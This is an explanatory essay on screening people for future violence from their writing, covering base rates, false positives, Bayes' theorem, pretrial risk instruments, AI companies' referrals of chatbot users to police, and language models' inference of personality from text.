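# Predicting who will commit violence from what people write: false positives, mislabelling and the comparison with Minority Report

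## What it means to screen people for future violence

Screening for future violence means checking everyone in a population, most of whom are not suspected of anything, for signs that they will later attack someone. The signs may be things people write, entries in police or health records, or personality traits that software infers from their writing.

On 24 November 2026, a man in his 40s in Namyangju, near Seoul, lost patience with Claude, a chatbot made by the American company Anthropic, and typed that he would blow up the company's headquarters. Anthropic passed the message and his user details to the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. Officers went to his home on 2 December, found nothing hazardous and closed the case, as New Vision reported in *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026).

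The Korean man told the police that he had sworn at the chatbot as a joke because its answers made him angry, according to 김 (2026), in *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?*. But whoever reads a message like his at the company has little more than the words to judge by. Someone planning an attack, someone drafting a thriller and someone venting anger might all type the same sentence. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledged that people talk to ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, about violence in ways that are "fictional, historical, political, personal, or potentially dangerous". A flag (the system's mark that a person or message may be dangerous) can also correctly identify a threat but wrongly suggest that its writer is dangerous. The Korean man did write a threat, but the police concluded that he posed no danger.

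Some schools pay for software that scans what pupils write on school accounts. Police forces and justice ministries look for future offenders in their records. The campaign group Statewatch learned from documents it obtained under freedom of information law that Britain's Ministry of Justice has worked with two police forces on a model to predict who is likely to commit murder. AI companies scan conversations with their chatbots and report some users to the police. OpenAI alone made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). Critics often call these practices "pre-crime", a word from Philip K. Dick's 1956 story "The Minority Report" for state action against a person over an offence they have not yet committed or attempted.

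### Four tasks that people confuse

"Predicting violence" covers at least four different jobs, and evidence about one of them often says little about the others.

Detecting a threat already made is the simplest kind of screening to describe. It involves working out what the writer wrote and meant. In September 2026 a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Investigators wrote in the arrest report that Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and threatening content, and that a human review team read her statements and reported them. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she now faces a felony charge under a Florida statute on written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or act of terrorism. According to the sheriff, she later said that she uses AI like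 a "diary". The charge concerns what she allegedly wrote, so bringing it doesn't require predicting a shooting. Mistakes in this kind of work are mostly misreadings, such as taking a joke or a song lyric for a threat.

Threat assessment starts with a person who has already worried somebody. The U.S. Secret Service, which guards American presidents, has a research centre for it. U.S. Secret Service (2019) described the method as identifying people who show threatening or concerning behaviour and then assessing the risk each of them poses. *What is a behavioral threat assessment in school?* (U.S. Secret Service, 2025) stresses that it is neither a criminal investigation nor a disciplinary process. U.S. Secret Service (2021) studied 67 plots against American schools that failed between 2006 and 2018, and found that every one failed because a bystander, often another pupil, noticed something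 and told someone who could help. The signs that bystanders noticed included open talk about the plan, other threatening behaviour and an unusual interest in weapons. This is decent evidence that people close to a plotter can raise the alarm in time, but it doesn't show how often bystanders report classmates who are planning nothing, because the study covered only foiled plots.

After a court convicts someone, officials fill in a risk instrument, a checklist or formula that turns facts about the person into a score for their risk of future offending. England and Wales use the Offender Assessment System (OASys). According to Statewatch, judges see its predictions when they pass sentence, and the predictions influence the category of prison a person goes to and decisions about release.

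Software that screens everyone for a profile compares each person with a pattern drawn from past offenders and flags whoever fits, even without a threat, a worried classmate or a conviction. The British homicide project resembles this kind of screening. Greater Manchester Police shared data on 100,000 to 500,000 people to develop the model, and Statewatch found that these included victims, witnesses and missing people as well as suspects.

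The false-positive problem is worst in profile screening, because almost everyone screened is harmless. In the other three tasks, a threat, a worrying act or a crime has already set the person apart from the general public. The Secret Service has advised schools against profiles for years. Its researchers found no demographic profile of a student attacker, and its 2018 guide, quoted in Campus Safety Magazine's *A Guide for Conducting Threat Assessments in Schools* (2018), advised schools not to focus solely on a pupil's personality traits or marks.

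In practice the four tasks overlap. A company that searches every conversation for threats has to screen just as many harmless people as one that looks for a profile. OpenAI also looks beyond explicit threats. Its criteria for going to the police can cover users who never mention a target, a means or a time, and it has trained ChatGPT to recognise "subtle warning signs" that show only across a long conversation. There may be good reasons for this, since a careful attacker might never type an explicit threat. But a reviewer who relies less on what the user actually said has to guess more about what sort of person would say it.

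### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose software screens 10,000 people, ten of whom would commit a serious attack within the next year if nobody stepped in. It flags nine of those ten, but also one in ten of the other 9,990 people.

| | Would attack | Would not attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags them | 9 | 999 | 1,008 |
| Software does not flag them | 1 | 8,991 | 8,992 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

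The base rate is the share of people screened who will commit the act in the period considered. Here it is 10 out of 10,000, or 0.1%.

The table has 999 false positives, which are people the system flags but who would not have committed the act. It also has one false negative, a person the system does not flag who goes on to commit the act and may kill people.

Sensitivity is the share of future offenders whom the system flags, which here is 9 out of 10, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless people whom it flags, which here is 999 out of 9,990, or 10%. Both are calculated down a column, so both start from people whose future is already known.

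A reviewer has only the list of people the software flagged, so she has to read across the top row. She needs the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flags that are correct. Here it is 9 out of 1,008, or about 0.9%. For every future attacker on her list, there are 111 people who would have hurt nobody.

So a salesman could truthfully say that this software catches 90% of attackers, even though 99% of the people it flags for the reviewer are harmless. It is very easy to mistake the salesman's figure for the chance that a flagged person is dangerous. Research on past attackers can be misread in the same way. The Secret Service found that most school attackers had told someone of their intent, that most were victims of bullying and that most had symptoms of mental illness. Those findings belong in the left-hand column because they show what share of attackers had each trait.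 They don't show what share of bullied or depressed pupils will ever attack anyone, which is surely tiny.

Accuracy is not much help either. The software in the table is right about 9,000 people out of 10,000, which makes it 90% accurate. A program that never flagged anybody would be right about 9,990 of them, making it 99.9% accurate, but it would miss all 10 people who went on to commit violence.

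Suppose the same software screens 1,000 people with convictions for violence, of whom 200 (again, an invented figure) would attack someone again. It flags 180 of the 200, and 80 of the 800 who would not. The PPV rises to 69% (180 out of 260) only because the base rate is higher. The software's sensitivity and false-positive rate are unchanged. This is why a good record in scoring convicted people does not carry over to screening a school.

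Real cases are rarely so easy to place in the table. A false positive is someone who *would not have* committed the act, and once police or teachers step in, nobody can observe what would have happened without them. If a school sends a pupil to a counsellor and the pupil never hurts anyone, the flag may have been wrong, or the counsellor may have helped. The Namyangju case is about as clear as such cases get, because the flat contained no explosives and police concluded there was no danger.

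Companies also publish very few of the figures in the table. OpenAI's 200-odd referrals are a total for one row, at the last stage of a long process, and Rijo noted that the company gave no baseline for comparison. An outsider cannot work out any of the percentages above without knowing how many of those users were dangerous and how many dangerous users the company missed.

### The parts of a screening system

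Every system that screens people for future violence, whether a paper checklist or a model that reads millions of chats, has an outcome to predict, signals, a score, a cut-off, a reviewer and an action.

The outcome is the act that the system is meant to predict, within a given period. This definition determines the base rate, since any assault in the next five years is far more common than a mass shooting in the next month. The Ministry of Justice wrote a separate document for the homicide project to define its "target variable", which is what the model has to predict. OpenAI's reviewers assess both whether a user has broken the company's rules and whether the user may commit violence. Many people could break the rules without posing any risk of violence.

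Signals are the facts used to make a prediction. OpenAI's systems analyse what users write and how they behave, using tools such as classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models and blocklists. The homicide project drew on police and government records. Its planners expected "health markers", including data on mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability, to have "significant predictive power". A signal can be useful on average and still apply to a great many harmless people, as health markers probably do.

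The score reduces the signals to a number or a level of concern. Some systems calculate it by formula, while in others a person assigns it, as when OpenAI's investigators use "structured criteria" to assess the overall risk of a serious case.

The cut-off is the score or level of concern above which somebody acts, and one system can have several. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, OpenAI bans users for breaking its rules on violence but notifies the police only when a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. The company judged that the chats of the person later suspected of the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada did not meet that standard. Moving the cut-off shifts people between the rows of the table but not between the columns, because the number of future attackers stays the same wherever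 the company sets it.

A reviewer looks at a flag before anything serious follows. At OpenAI, trained staff read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern over time, then dismiss the case, escalate it or enforce the rules. The company gives the sensible reason that automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". If reviewers throw out most of the false positives and keep most of the real dangers, the PPV of the referrals that reach the police will be much higher than that of the software's raw flags, so any published figure should be labelled with the stage it describes.

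The action is what finally happens to the person, and it determines how much harm a false positive does. Most users whom OpenAI penalises deal only with the company, and they can appeal against a ban. Police officers went to the door of the man in Namyangju, with a tactical unit on standby.

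## Why most people flagged for a rare act are flagged wrongly

The invented software that screened 10,000 people caught nine out of ten future attackers, yet 99% of the people it flagged were harmless. Any system that looks for something this rare will be wrong about most of the people it flags unless it almost never flags a harmless person, so this result isn't a sign of bad software. Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, shows how rare those false flags have to be.

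### Bayes' theorem in odds form

The theorem is easiest to use with odds, which compare the number of cases that go one way with the number that go the other. If 10 out of 10,000 people are future attackers, there are 10 attackers to 9,990 harmless people, or odds of 1 to 999. Statisticians call these the prior odds because they apply before the software has analysed anyone's writing.

Now write N for the number of people screened, π for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and q for the false-positive rate.

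1. Nπ people will attack someone. The system flags a share s of them, which makes Nπs correct flags.
2. The other N(1 − π) people will not. The system flags a share q of them, which makes N(1 − π)q false positives.
3. Divide the correct flags by the false ones. N cancels out, which leaves:

correct flags ÷ false flags = [π ÷ (1 − π)] × [s ÷ q]

The left-hand side is the odds that a flagged person is dangerous, known as the posterior odds. The first bracket on the right is the prior odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the system flags a future attacker than a harmless person. So the whole theorem comes down to one multiplication:

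posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The software in the example has a likelihood ratio of 9 (90% divided by 10%). Multiplying odds of 1 to 999 by 9 gives 9 to 999, or 1 to 111. The share of flags that are correct equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so one flagged person in 112 is dangerous, or 0.9%, as in the table.

For half of the flags to be right, the likelihood ratio has to be as large as the odds against someone being an attacker. If those odds are 999 to 1, the system must be 999 times as likely to flag an attacker as a harmless person. The system in the example is 9 times as likely to do so.

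Catching more attackers barely reduces the share of flags that are wrong. Catching all ten instead of nine would raise the software's likelihood ratio from 9 to 10, while cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 90. So the false-positive rate is the number to ask a vendor about.

### Seventy years of the same warning

Psychologists met the problem in the 1950s, when they were trying to predict which patients would kill themselves. Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, set out limits on predicting suicide and pointed out that they apply to any other rare behaviour or event. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, extended the argument to psychological tests in general ("antecedent probability" is an older name for the base rate). They argued that a test should lead to more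 correct decisions than using the base rates alone.

No realistic test for a rare act is right more often than a program that never flags anybody. Requiring a test to beat that program may be too strict, because the comparison counts a missed killer and a needless interview as one mistake each, and hardly anyone thinks they are equally serious.

In *On the Justifications for Civil Commitment* (1968), the lawyer Joseph Livermore, the psychiatrist Carl Malmquist and the psychologist Paul Meehl asked when a state may lock up a mentally ill person who has committed no crime. They imagined a test that correctly classifies 95% of people who will kill and 95% of people who won't, and they assumed that one person in a thousand will kill. Among 100,000 people, the test would flag 95 of the 100 who will kill, along with 4,995 of the 99,900 who won't.

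In odds, that is 1 to 999 multiplied by 19, or about 1 to 53. The article's question is how anyone could defend locking up 54 harmless people to keep one dangerous man off the streets, though the 54 seems to include the dangerous man. The comparison is with the old criminal-law maxim that it is better for ten guilty men to go free than for one innocent man to suffer.

Livermore and colleagues did not think a psychiatrist's personal judgment would fix the test. They knew of about 60 studies comparing clinicians with statistical formulas, and only one clearly favoured the clinicians.

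The numbers above were invented, but suicide researchers later tested prediction on real patients. Alex Pokorny followed 4,800 consecutive patients admitted to the psychiatric service of an American veterans' hospital and rated them on most of the measures that earlier researchers had linked to suicide. He reported in *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983) that many of the measures correlated with later suicides, but every attempt to identify which patients would die by suicide failed. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) reports that 96.3% of his high-risk predictions were false positives, and that more than half of the suicides happened among patients in the low-risk group. It adds that every prospective study since has found something similar.

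Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, complain that researchers have been repeating the point since the 1950s without much effect on clinical practice. They borrow the example of a test that correctly classifies 99% of the people who will die by suicide and 99% of those who won't. In a group where one person in five will die by suicide, 96% of the people the test flags are flagged correctly, but when the same test is used on the whole American population, where the rate is 13 per 100,000, only 1.3% are.

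Suicide and violence against others have different warning signs, so none of these percentages carry over to attackers. The multiplication does.

### A chatbot with 1.2 billion users

AI companies screen far larger populations than those Rosen considered. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, 1,000 of whom will carry out a serious attack in the next year, and the company's software flags 90% of those 1,000 and only 0.1% of everybody else. All four numbers are assumptions, and the last two are generous estimates of the software's accuracy. The false-positive rate is a hundred times lower than in the 10,000-person example, and the likelihood ratio is 900.

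| | Would attack | Would not attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags them | 900 | 1,199,999 | 1,200,899 |
| Software does not flag them | 100 | 1,198,799,001 | 1,198,799,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,199,999,000 | 1,200,000,000 |

The software flags 900 users correctly and about 1.2 million wrongly. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged users who are dangerous, is about 0.075%, or roughly one in 1,334.

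The flag is informative, since it raises the chance that a user is an attacker from about one in 1.2 million to one in 1,334, but that chance is still small. Teismann and colleagues describe the same problem in a study of more than 80,000 people. Among those who thought about suicide or self-harm almost every day, 10 in 3,000 died by suicide over the study period, compared with 1 in 3,000 among those who never did. Their risk was ten times as high, but 99.7% of them did not die by suicide.

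Most flags would still be wrong if the invented numbers were more favourable. If there were 10,000 attackers instead of 1,000, about 0.7% of the flags would be correct. A false-positive rate ten times lower would give about the same result, because either change multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by ten. For half the flags to be correct with 1,000 attackers, the software could make only 900 false flags in the whole year, or one for every 1.3 million harmless users. The 0.1% false-positive rate also covers everything a user types in that year. If someone sends a thousand messages, any of them could trigger a false flag, so a yearly rate of 0.1% already requires the software to misread no more than about one message in a million.

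The time window also matters, because police officers usually want to know about the next few days, and fewer people will attack someone in a few days than in a year. Teismann and colleagues modelled this effect for suicide among patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital, using published suicide rates and the accuracy found in a review of 37 studies. They estimated about 77 false positives for each correct prediction over a year, about 660 over a week, and about 4,600 over a single day. Their model keeps the accuracy fixed as the window shrinks, which may overstate the false positives over short periods. A sign that appears only in the last days before an act would work better over a short window than a long one, but researchers would first have to find such a sign. OpenAI's standard for going to the police refers to "imminent" danger, which is harder to predict correctly than danger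 over a longer period unless the evidence is also stronger.

The 1.2 million names in the example are those that would reach the first reviewer. No company would send them all to the police. OpenAI made a little over 200 referrals in a quarter, which shows how much its later stages filter out.

### The likelihood ratio wall

Violence is much more common among the defendants courts assess than among a chatbot company's users, but Marco Pollanen, a mathematician at Trent University in Canada, thinks that even in court a label of "high risk" for violence is usually wrong. American courts use risk instruments to score more than a million defendants a year before trial, and the scores influence who stays in jail. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) focuses on arrests for a violent felony while the defendant is out awaiting trial, which happen to between 2% and 5% of defendants in most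 places.

He turns the odds formula round. Instead of asking what share of flags will be correct, he picks a share α and asks how strong the instrument must be to reach it:

likelihood ratio ≥ [α ÷ (1 − α)] × [(1 − π) ÷ π]

For half of the flags to be right, the first bracket is 1, and at a base rate of 3% the second is 97 ÷ 3, or about 32. Pollanen works out these minimum likelihood ratios:

| Share of flags correct | Base rate 10% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 3% | Base rate 2% | Base rate 1% |
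|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.0 | 6.3 | 10.8 | 16.3 | 33 |
| 50% | 9.0 | 19 | 32.3 | 49 | 99 |
| 75% | 27 | 57 | 97 | 147 | 297 |
| 90% | 81 | 171 | 291 | 441 | 891 |

By one estimate, current instruments are between 2 and 6 times as likely to flag someone who will commit violence as someone who won't. At a 3% base rate, between about 6% and 16% of their flags are correct. The same calculation applies to any method, including a neural network or a judge's hunch, because it doesn't depend on how the flag was produced.

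The mathematics is beyond dispute and, as he says, standard in epidemiology. The estimate of 2 to 6 is less certain. Part of it comes from COMPAS, a commercial risk instrument, and a dataset of 4,743 defendants from Broward County, Florida, published by the news organisation ProPublica. COMPAS had flagged 39.6% of the defendants who went on to a violent re-arrest and 9.2% of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. The data define violent re-offending more broadly than a pretrial felony arrest, so the base rate was higher, at 17.3%. Out of every 1,000 defendants like these, COMPAS would correctly flag about 69 and wrongly flag about 76, a PPV of 47%.

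If the base rate falls to 3%, the same instrument correctly flags 12 people in 1,000 and wrongly flags 89, so 12% of its flags are correct.

A developer who sees this may offer to recalibrate the scores, which means rescaling them so that, for example, about 10% of the people rated at a 10% risk re-offend. Pollanen proves that this cannot help if the rescaling keeps people in the same order. Suppose a court acts on scores of 8 and above, and recalibration relabels a score of 8 as "12% risk". The new label is more accurate, but the same defendants are at or above the cutoff. The shares of future offenders and of harmless people who meet the cutoff are therefore unchanged, and so is the likelihood ratio.

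To make the result concrete for judges, he adapts a measure from medicine, the number of patients doctors need to treat for one to benefit. His "number needed to detain" is how many flagged defendants a court must lock up to prevent one violent offence. It is 1 divided by the PPV, and it assumes that detention prevents the offence. With a likelihood ratio of 4, it is 6 at a base rate of 5%, 9 at 3% and 25 at 1%. He would like risk reports to carry a plain warning that about one in nine flags for violence is correct.

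Nobody can know what the detained defendants would have done if released, and they may be more dangerous than the rest. Pollanen accepts this as the strongest objection to his analysis, but notes that even if the base rate were doubled to 6%, the required likelihood ratio would still be about 16.

### Heavier policing makes the flags worse

The same paper has a second result, about groups that the police watch more closely than others. If residents of two neighbourhoods commit violence at the same rate but police patrol one more heavily, harmless people there will pick up more arrests and pending charges. An instrument that counts these entries will flag more of those harmless people but catch the same share of the dangerous ones. This lowers the likelihood ratio, and so lowers the best PPV the instrument can reach.

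Pollanen gives an invented example with ten risk factors and two groups, one lightly policed and one heavily policed, each with a base rate of 3%. Each factor applies to 15% of harmless people in the lightly policed group and 35% in the heavily policed one. The false-positive rates are 1.1% and 14.8% respectively. In the lightly policed group 64% of flags are correct, compared with 11% in the heavily policed one. The formula contains no prejudice and the cut-off is the same for both groups, so the difference comes entirely from the records used as input.

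The size of that gap depends on the assumptions. In the model, dangerous people in both groups have equally long records, though heavier policing would presumably lengthen dangerous people's records too. When he allows for some of that, the gap shrinks from about sixfold to about fivefold. In the Broward data, Black defendants had 1.8 times as many risk factors on average as white defendants, and among those with no later violent re-arrest, COMPAS flagged Black defendants 2.9 times as often (14.2% against 4.9%). That fits the theory but doesn't prove that policing caused the difference, and he doesn't claim that it does. Re-arrest also depends partly on where the police are.

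He acknowledges that the evidence is narrow. It concerns re-arrest before trial and comes from one public dataset that may not represent the country. The result about policing comes from a simplified model of instruments that add up points.

The word "wall" is also slightly too strong, because an instrument's likelihood ratio depends on its cut-off. Raising the cut-off usually raises the ratio, since only the most extreme cases stay above it. But the instrument then flags very few people and misses most of the violence, as Pollanen himself says of another widely used instrument, the Public Safety Assessment.

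Suicide research has an example of this trade-off. Ben-Ari's 2015 study of 82,500 American veterans of the Gulf War reached a likelihood ratio of 55, and 60% of its flags for self-harm were correct, but it missed nearly three quarters of the people who harmed themselves.

### Why the usual accuracy figure hides the problem

Developers seldom publish the PPV. They usually publish the AUC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible cut-off. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen future offender gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless person. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

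The AUC compares one offender with one harmless person, so it doesn't reflect how many harmless people there are. Pollanen shows that with an AUC of 0.70, about 70% of flags are correct if half of the population will offend, about 25% if 10% will, and about 10% if 3% will. A review he cites found a median AUC of 0.68 for violent re-offending across 19 instruments.

A much higher AUC does not solve this at the scale of a chatbot. With an AUC of 0.99, a harmless user would outrank an attacker 1% of the time. Among 1.2 billion users, an average of 12 million harmless people would therefore rank above each attacker.

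In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records and found the same gap in real systems. The AUCs ranged from 0.69 to a strong 0.93, and the likelihood ratios from 6.5 to 9.9, but only 6% to 17% of the flags were correct.

A published PPV can mislead if the researchers chose the base rate. Many studies compare a group of known cases with a similar number of other people, so about half of the sample has the outcome. In Edgcomb's 2023 study of 600 children in American emergency departments, which the review included, 47% of the children were cases and the PPV was 90%. The likelihood ratio was 10.4. In a population where 0.7% of people harm themselves, about 7% of the flags from a system with that ratio would be correct. Testing threat-detection software on equal numbers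 of attackers' messages and ordinary ones will inflate its PPV in the same way.

### Would more signals help?

One objection is that only crude tests flag so many people wrongly. Vanderplas and Vanderplas argued in *Multiple-Versus Single-Index Predictors of Dangerousness, Suicide, and Other Rare Behaviors* that over-prediction is a problem for predictors that rely on a single index. They constructed a three-variable rule that, for an event affecting 100 people in 100,000, identifies 70% of the true cases and wrongly flags nobody.

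The example correctly shows that a low base rate doesn't make good prediction logically impossible. But its result depends on the assumption that the rule never flags a harmless person. If the rule wrongly flagged one harmless person in a thousand, only about 41% of its flags would be correct. Combining signals helps when it raises the likelihood ratio, but whether three real variables behave like the invented ones would have to be tested.

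Checking more signals can also produce more false alarms. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks 1,000 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each indicator and matches five on average, but about 226 innocent people in every million will reach 15. The chance of matching 15 particular indicators is only about 3 in 10^35, but the system accepts *any* 15 of the 1,000. At the same rate, a service with 1.2 billion users would wrongly flag about 270,000. His calculation treats the indicators as independent, and he argues that the links between them in real life make the problem worse.

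### What a specific threat changes

The best objection to the 1.2-billion-user example is that reviewers at AI companies investigate only people who have written something alarming, not random users. People who make specific threats surely have a higher base rate of violence than users overall.

Screening a group in which the act is more common can greatly increase the share of flags that are correct. Spittal and colleagues calculated this share for a system with a likelihood ratio of 10. For suicide in the general population, 0.1% of its flags would be correct. Among people who had left hospital after harming themselves, 17% would be correct for suicide and 66% for further self-harm, which is far more common.

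Even in a group with a moderately higher base rate, most people flagged can still be flagged wrongly. Livermore and colleagues supposed, for the sake of argument, that people with paranoia kill five times as often as others. Locking them all up would mean confining 199 harmless people for each killer. Confining only those flagged by the 95%-accurate test would still mean confining about ten harmless people for each killer.

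Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 300 of the 1,000 future attackers among chatbot users type a specific threat, and that one in 10,000 harmless users does too, out of anger or as a joke. The threats would then come from 300 attackers and 120,000 harmless people. That is one attacker for every 400 harmless people, compared with one for every 1.2 million among all users, but a reviewer who treated every threat as real would still be wrong more than 99% of the time.

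So the reviewer needs further evidence. Suppose 60% of the attackers who made threats also named a place and a date and asked about getting a weapon, and only one in 200 of the harmless people who made threats did. Flagging only the people who did all of this would leave 180 attackers and 600 harmless people, so 23% of the flags would be correct, up from 0.075%.

Further evidence improves the prediction only if two conditions are met. First, it has to add something the threat didn't already show. People who type threats often name places too, so the reviewer needs to know how common such details are among *people who make threats*. If she uses the figure for all users, she counts the same anger twice and becomes far too confident. Second, somebody has to measure these rates by studying both the few people who typed a threat and went on to attack and the many, like the man in Namyangju, who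 typed one and did nothing.

Even a mistaken flag may be a sign of later risk. *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?* examined Norwegian adolescents whom a model had wrongly flagged. Depending on the cut-off, they were three to seven times as likely to later report a first suicide attempt as those the model had correctly not flagged. That could justify offering them help, but it is a much weaker reason for sending police to someone's home.

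The narrower search also misses most attackers, which its PPV doesn't measure. In the example, it finds 180 of the 1,000 attackers. Another 700 never typed a threat, and to look for them the company would have to go back to screening everyone else, a group with about one attacker for every 1.7 million non-attackers.

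## What a person's words and personality reveal about future violence

Most of the attackers in the last example never typed a threat, so a company would need some other sign in their writing to find them, such as signs of their personality. If callous or hostile people are more often violent, and software can measure those traits from someone's messages, it could flag that person before they threaten anyone. Researchers have measured both how well software infers personality from text and how closely personality is tied to violence.

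### Estimating personality from text

Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). People get a score on each by filling in a questionnaire about themselves. To test how well software can estimate these scores from what people wrote or said, researchers calculate the correlation, r, between its estimates and the questionnaire scores. An r of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

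If 1,000 people take the questionnaire, software with an r of 0.4 will put only about 27 of the 100 highest scorers on a trait in its own top 100, compared with 10 by guessing.

The first programs counted words. The best known, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), sorts words into categories such as emotions and social concerns and measures how often a person uses each. Later programs used data from large groups of volunteers to find which words or Facebook "likes" went with particular scores on personality questionnaires. These methods found links between writing and personality, but most were weak. Counting words also can't distinguish "I'll kill him" from "that joke killed me".

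Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, use the whole passage, and a researcher can ask one for a personality score. In an early test, Peters and Matz used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on *MyPersonality*, a collection of Facebook posts from 2007 to 2012, and got correlations of 0.29 to 0.33, according to *Can LLMs Assess Personality* (2026). For *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) gave two newer models two years of Facebook posts from 1,214 Italians. Even after they averaged many estimates for each person, the correlations ranged only from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness.

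The two models' scores agreed with each other (0.58 to 0.83) far more than with people's own questionnaire answers. A second model giving the same answer is therefore weak evidence that the first is right, because both may be making the same mistake. Part of the gap comes from the questionnaire, though, which had only two questions per trait. Such a rough measure makes any estimate look less accurate than it is.

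Speech about daily life has given better results. Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, asked 108 adults to record a one-minute video about the day's most significant event each day for about two weeks. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the transcripts for problems such as distress, impulsiveness and antagonism. The averaged scores correlated at 0.42 with participants' self-reports, about as well as ratings by friends, relatives and clinicians usually do. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, reported similarly good agreement for the Big Five personality traits. *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, a University of Michigan press release about that study, suggests that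 AI may understand you better than your family does, but states that the study did not compare AI's judgments with those of friends or family.

Other recent work is much less encouraging. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 518 people, averaging nearly 3,000 words each. When the researchers simply asked GPT-5 mini for personality scores, the best correlation was 0.16 and several were slightly negative. Their earlier paper on the same interviews, *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), tested four models and reported no correlation above 0.27, although GPT-4.1 mini gave very consistent scores when asked again.

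GPT-4.1 mini did much better after Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further on interviews paired with questionnaire scores). It reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, but stayed slightly below zero for openness. The high figures come from one held-out fifth of the sample, about 100 people. The interviews came from five earlier studies of groups such as firefighters, students and patients with multiple sclerosis, and each study asked its own questions. The model may therefore have learned partly to recognise which group someone belonged to, which would not help it with people outside those groups.

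All these models are older than the best ones now available, and a stronger model would probably extract more. But screening software has only what people volunteer, and this limit matters most for the traits most closely related to violence. Antagonism, which covers callous, manipulative and hostile behaviour, was one of the two scores in the diary study that did not match the ratings of clinical interviewers (r below 0.15). The participants' own daily reports did no better. Ringwald and colleagues suggest that people don't bring up such behaviour when they talk freely about their day, though they will admit to it if asked.

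Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity*, compared 114 American Reddit users' answers to a personality questionnaire with nearly 57,000 comments the same people had posted. The questionnaire included items such as "I enjoy watching people in pain". None of the four dark traits it measured, including sadism, significantly predicted how toxic a person's comments were or any other feature of their language. With so few participants, the study could have missed a weak link. However, people who said they were often uncivil online did write more negatively.

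The wording of the question can also produce false positives. In *Mind Reading or Misreading*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) asked five language models whether a text showed a given trait. Adding detailed psychological descriptions to the request reduced unusable answers but made the models more likely to answer yes. A company that gives its software a long list of warning signs may get the same effect.

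### How strongly personality is tied to violence

Psychopathy, a pattern of callousness, manipulation and disregard for other people's rights, has one of the strongest links to aggression of any trait. *The Co-occurrence of Self-Harm and Aggression* cites a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 53 studies. Psychopathy correlated at 0.36 with violence committed for gain and 0.35 with violence in reaction to provocation. *The Relation Between Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression* reports a correlation of 0.30 with sexual aggression and 0.18 with rape alone, though the correlation with rape was not statistically significant.

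Hostility and anger matter too. *Aggressive behavior and metacognitive functions* followed patients with mental disorders for a year and scored how aggressively they behaved. Patients with a history of violence scored 1.86 times as high as those without one, and each extra point on a scale of lasting anger was associated with a score about 7% higher. These results compare patients with one another, but a screening company needs a comparison with the general public. *Personality disorders, violence and antisocial behaviour* pooled studies that made that comparison and found more antisocial behaviour, including violence, among people with antisocial or borderline personality disorder.

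The links are real, but they are links to fights, assaults and threats, which are far more common than the attacks that schools and AI companies most want to prevent. The traits are also much more common than the attacks. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, put psychopathy at 4.5% of adults, though the figure depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In the earlier example of 10,000 people with ten future attackers, 450 would be psychopathic. Even if all ten attackers were among them and software identified every psychopathic person without error, 440 of the 450 flags would be wrong.

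### How the signal weakens between trait and text

Software that uses personality to predict violence from text has to infer personality from the words and then violence from the personality, and each step loses information. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much.

Suppose people who will commit violence score, on average, one standard deviation higher on some trait than people who won't. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and a gap of one means the average violent person scores higher than 84% of harmless people. This gap is slightly larger than the one for psychopathy, where the correlation of 0.36 would amount to about 0.8 standard deviations in a sample where half the people were violent.

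1. The system flags anyone who scores as high as the top 1% of harmless people. If scores follow the familiar bell curve, that puts the cut-off 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average.
2. The violent group's average is 1, so for them the cut-off is only 1.33 standard deviations above average. About 9% of them exceed it, so the likelihood ratio is about 9.
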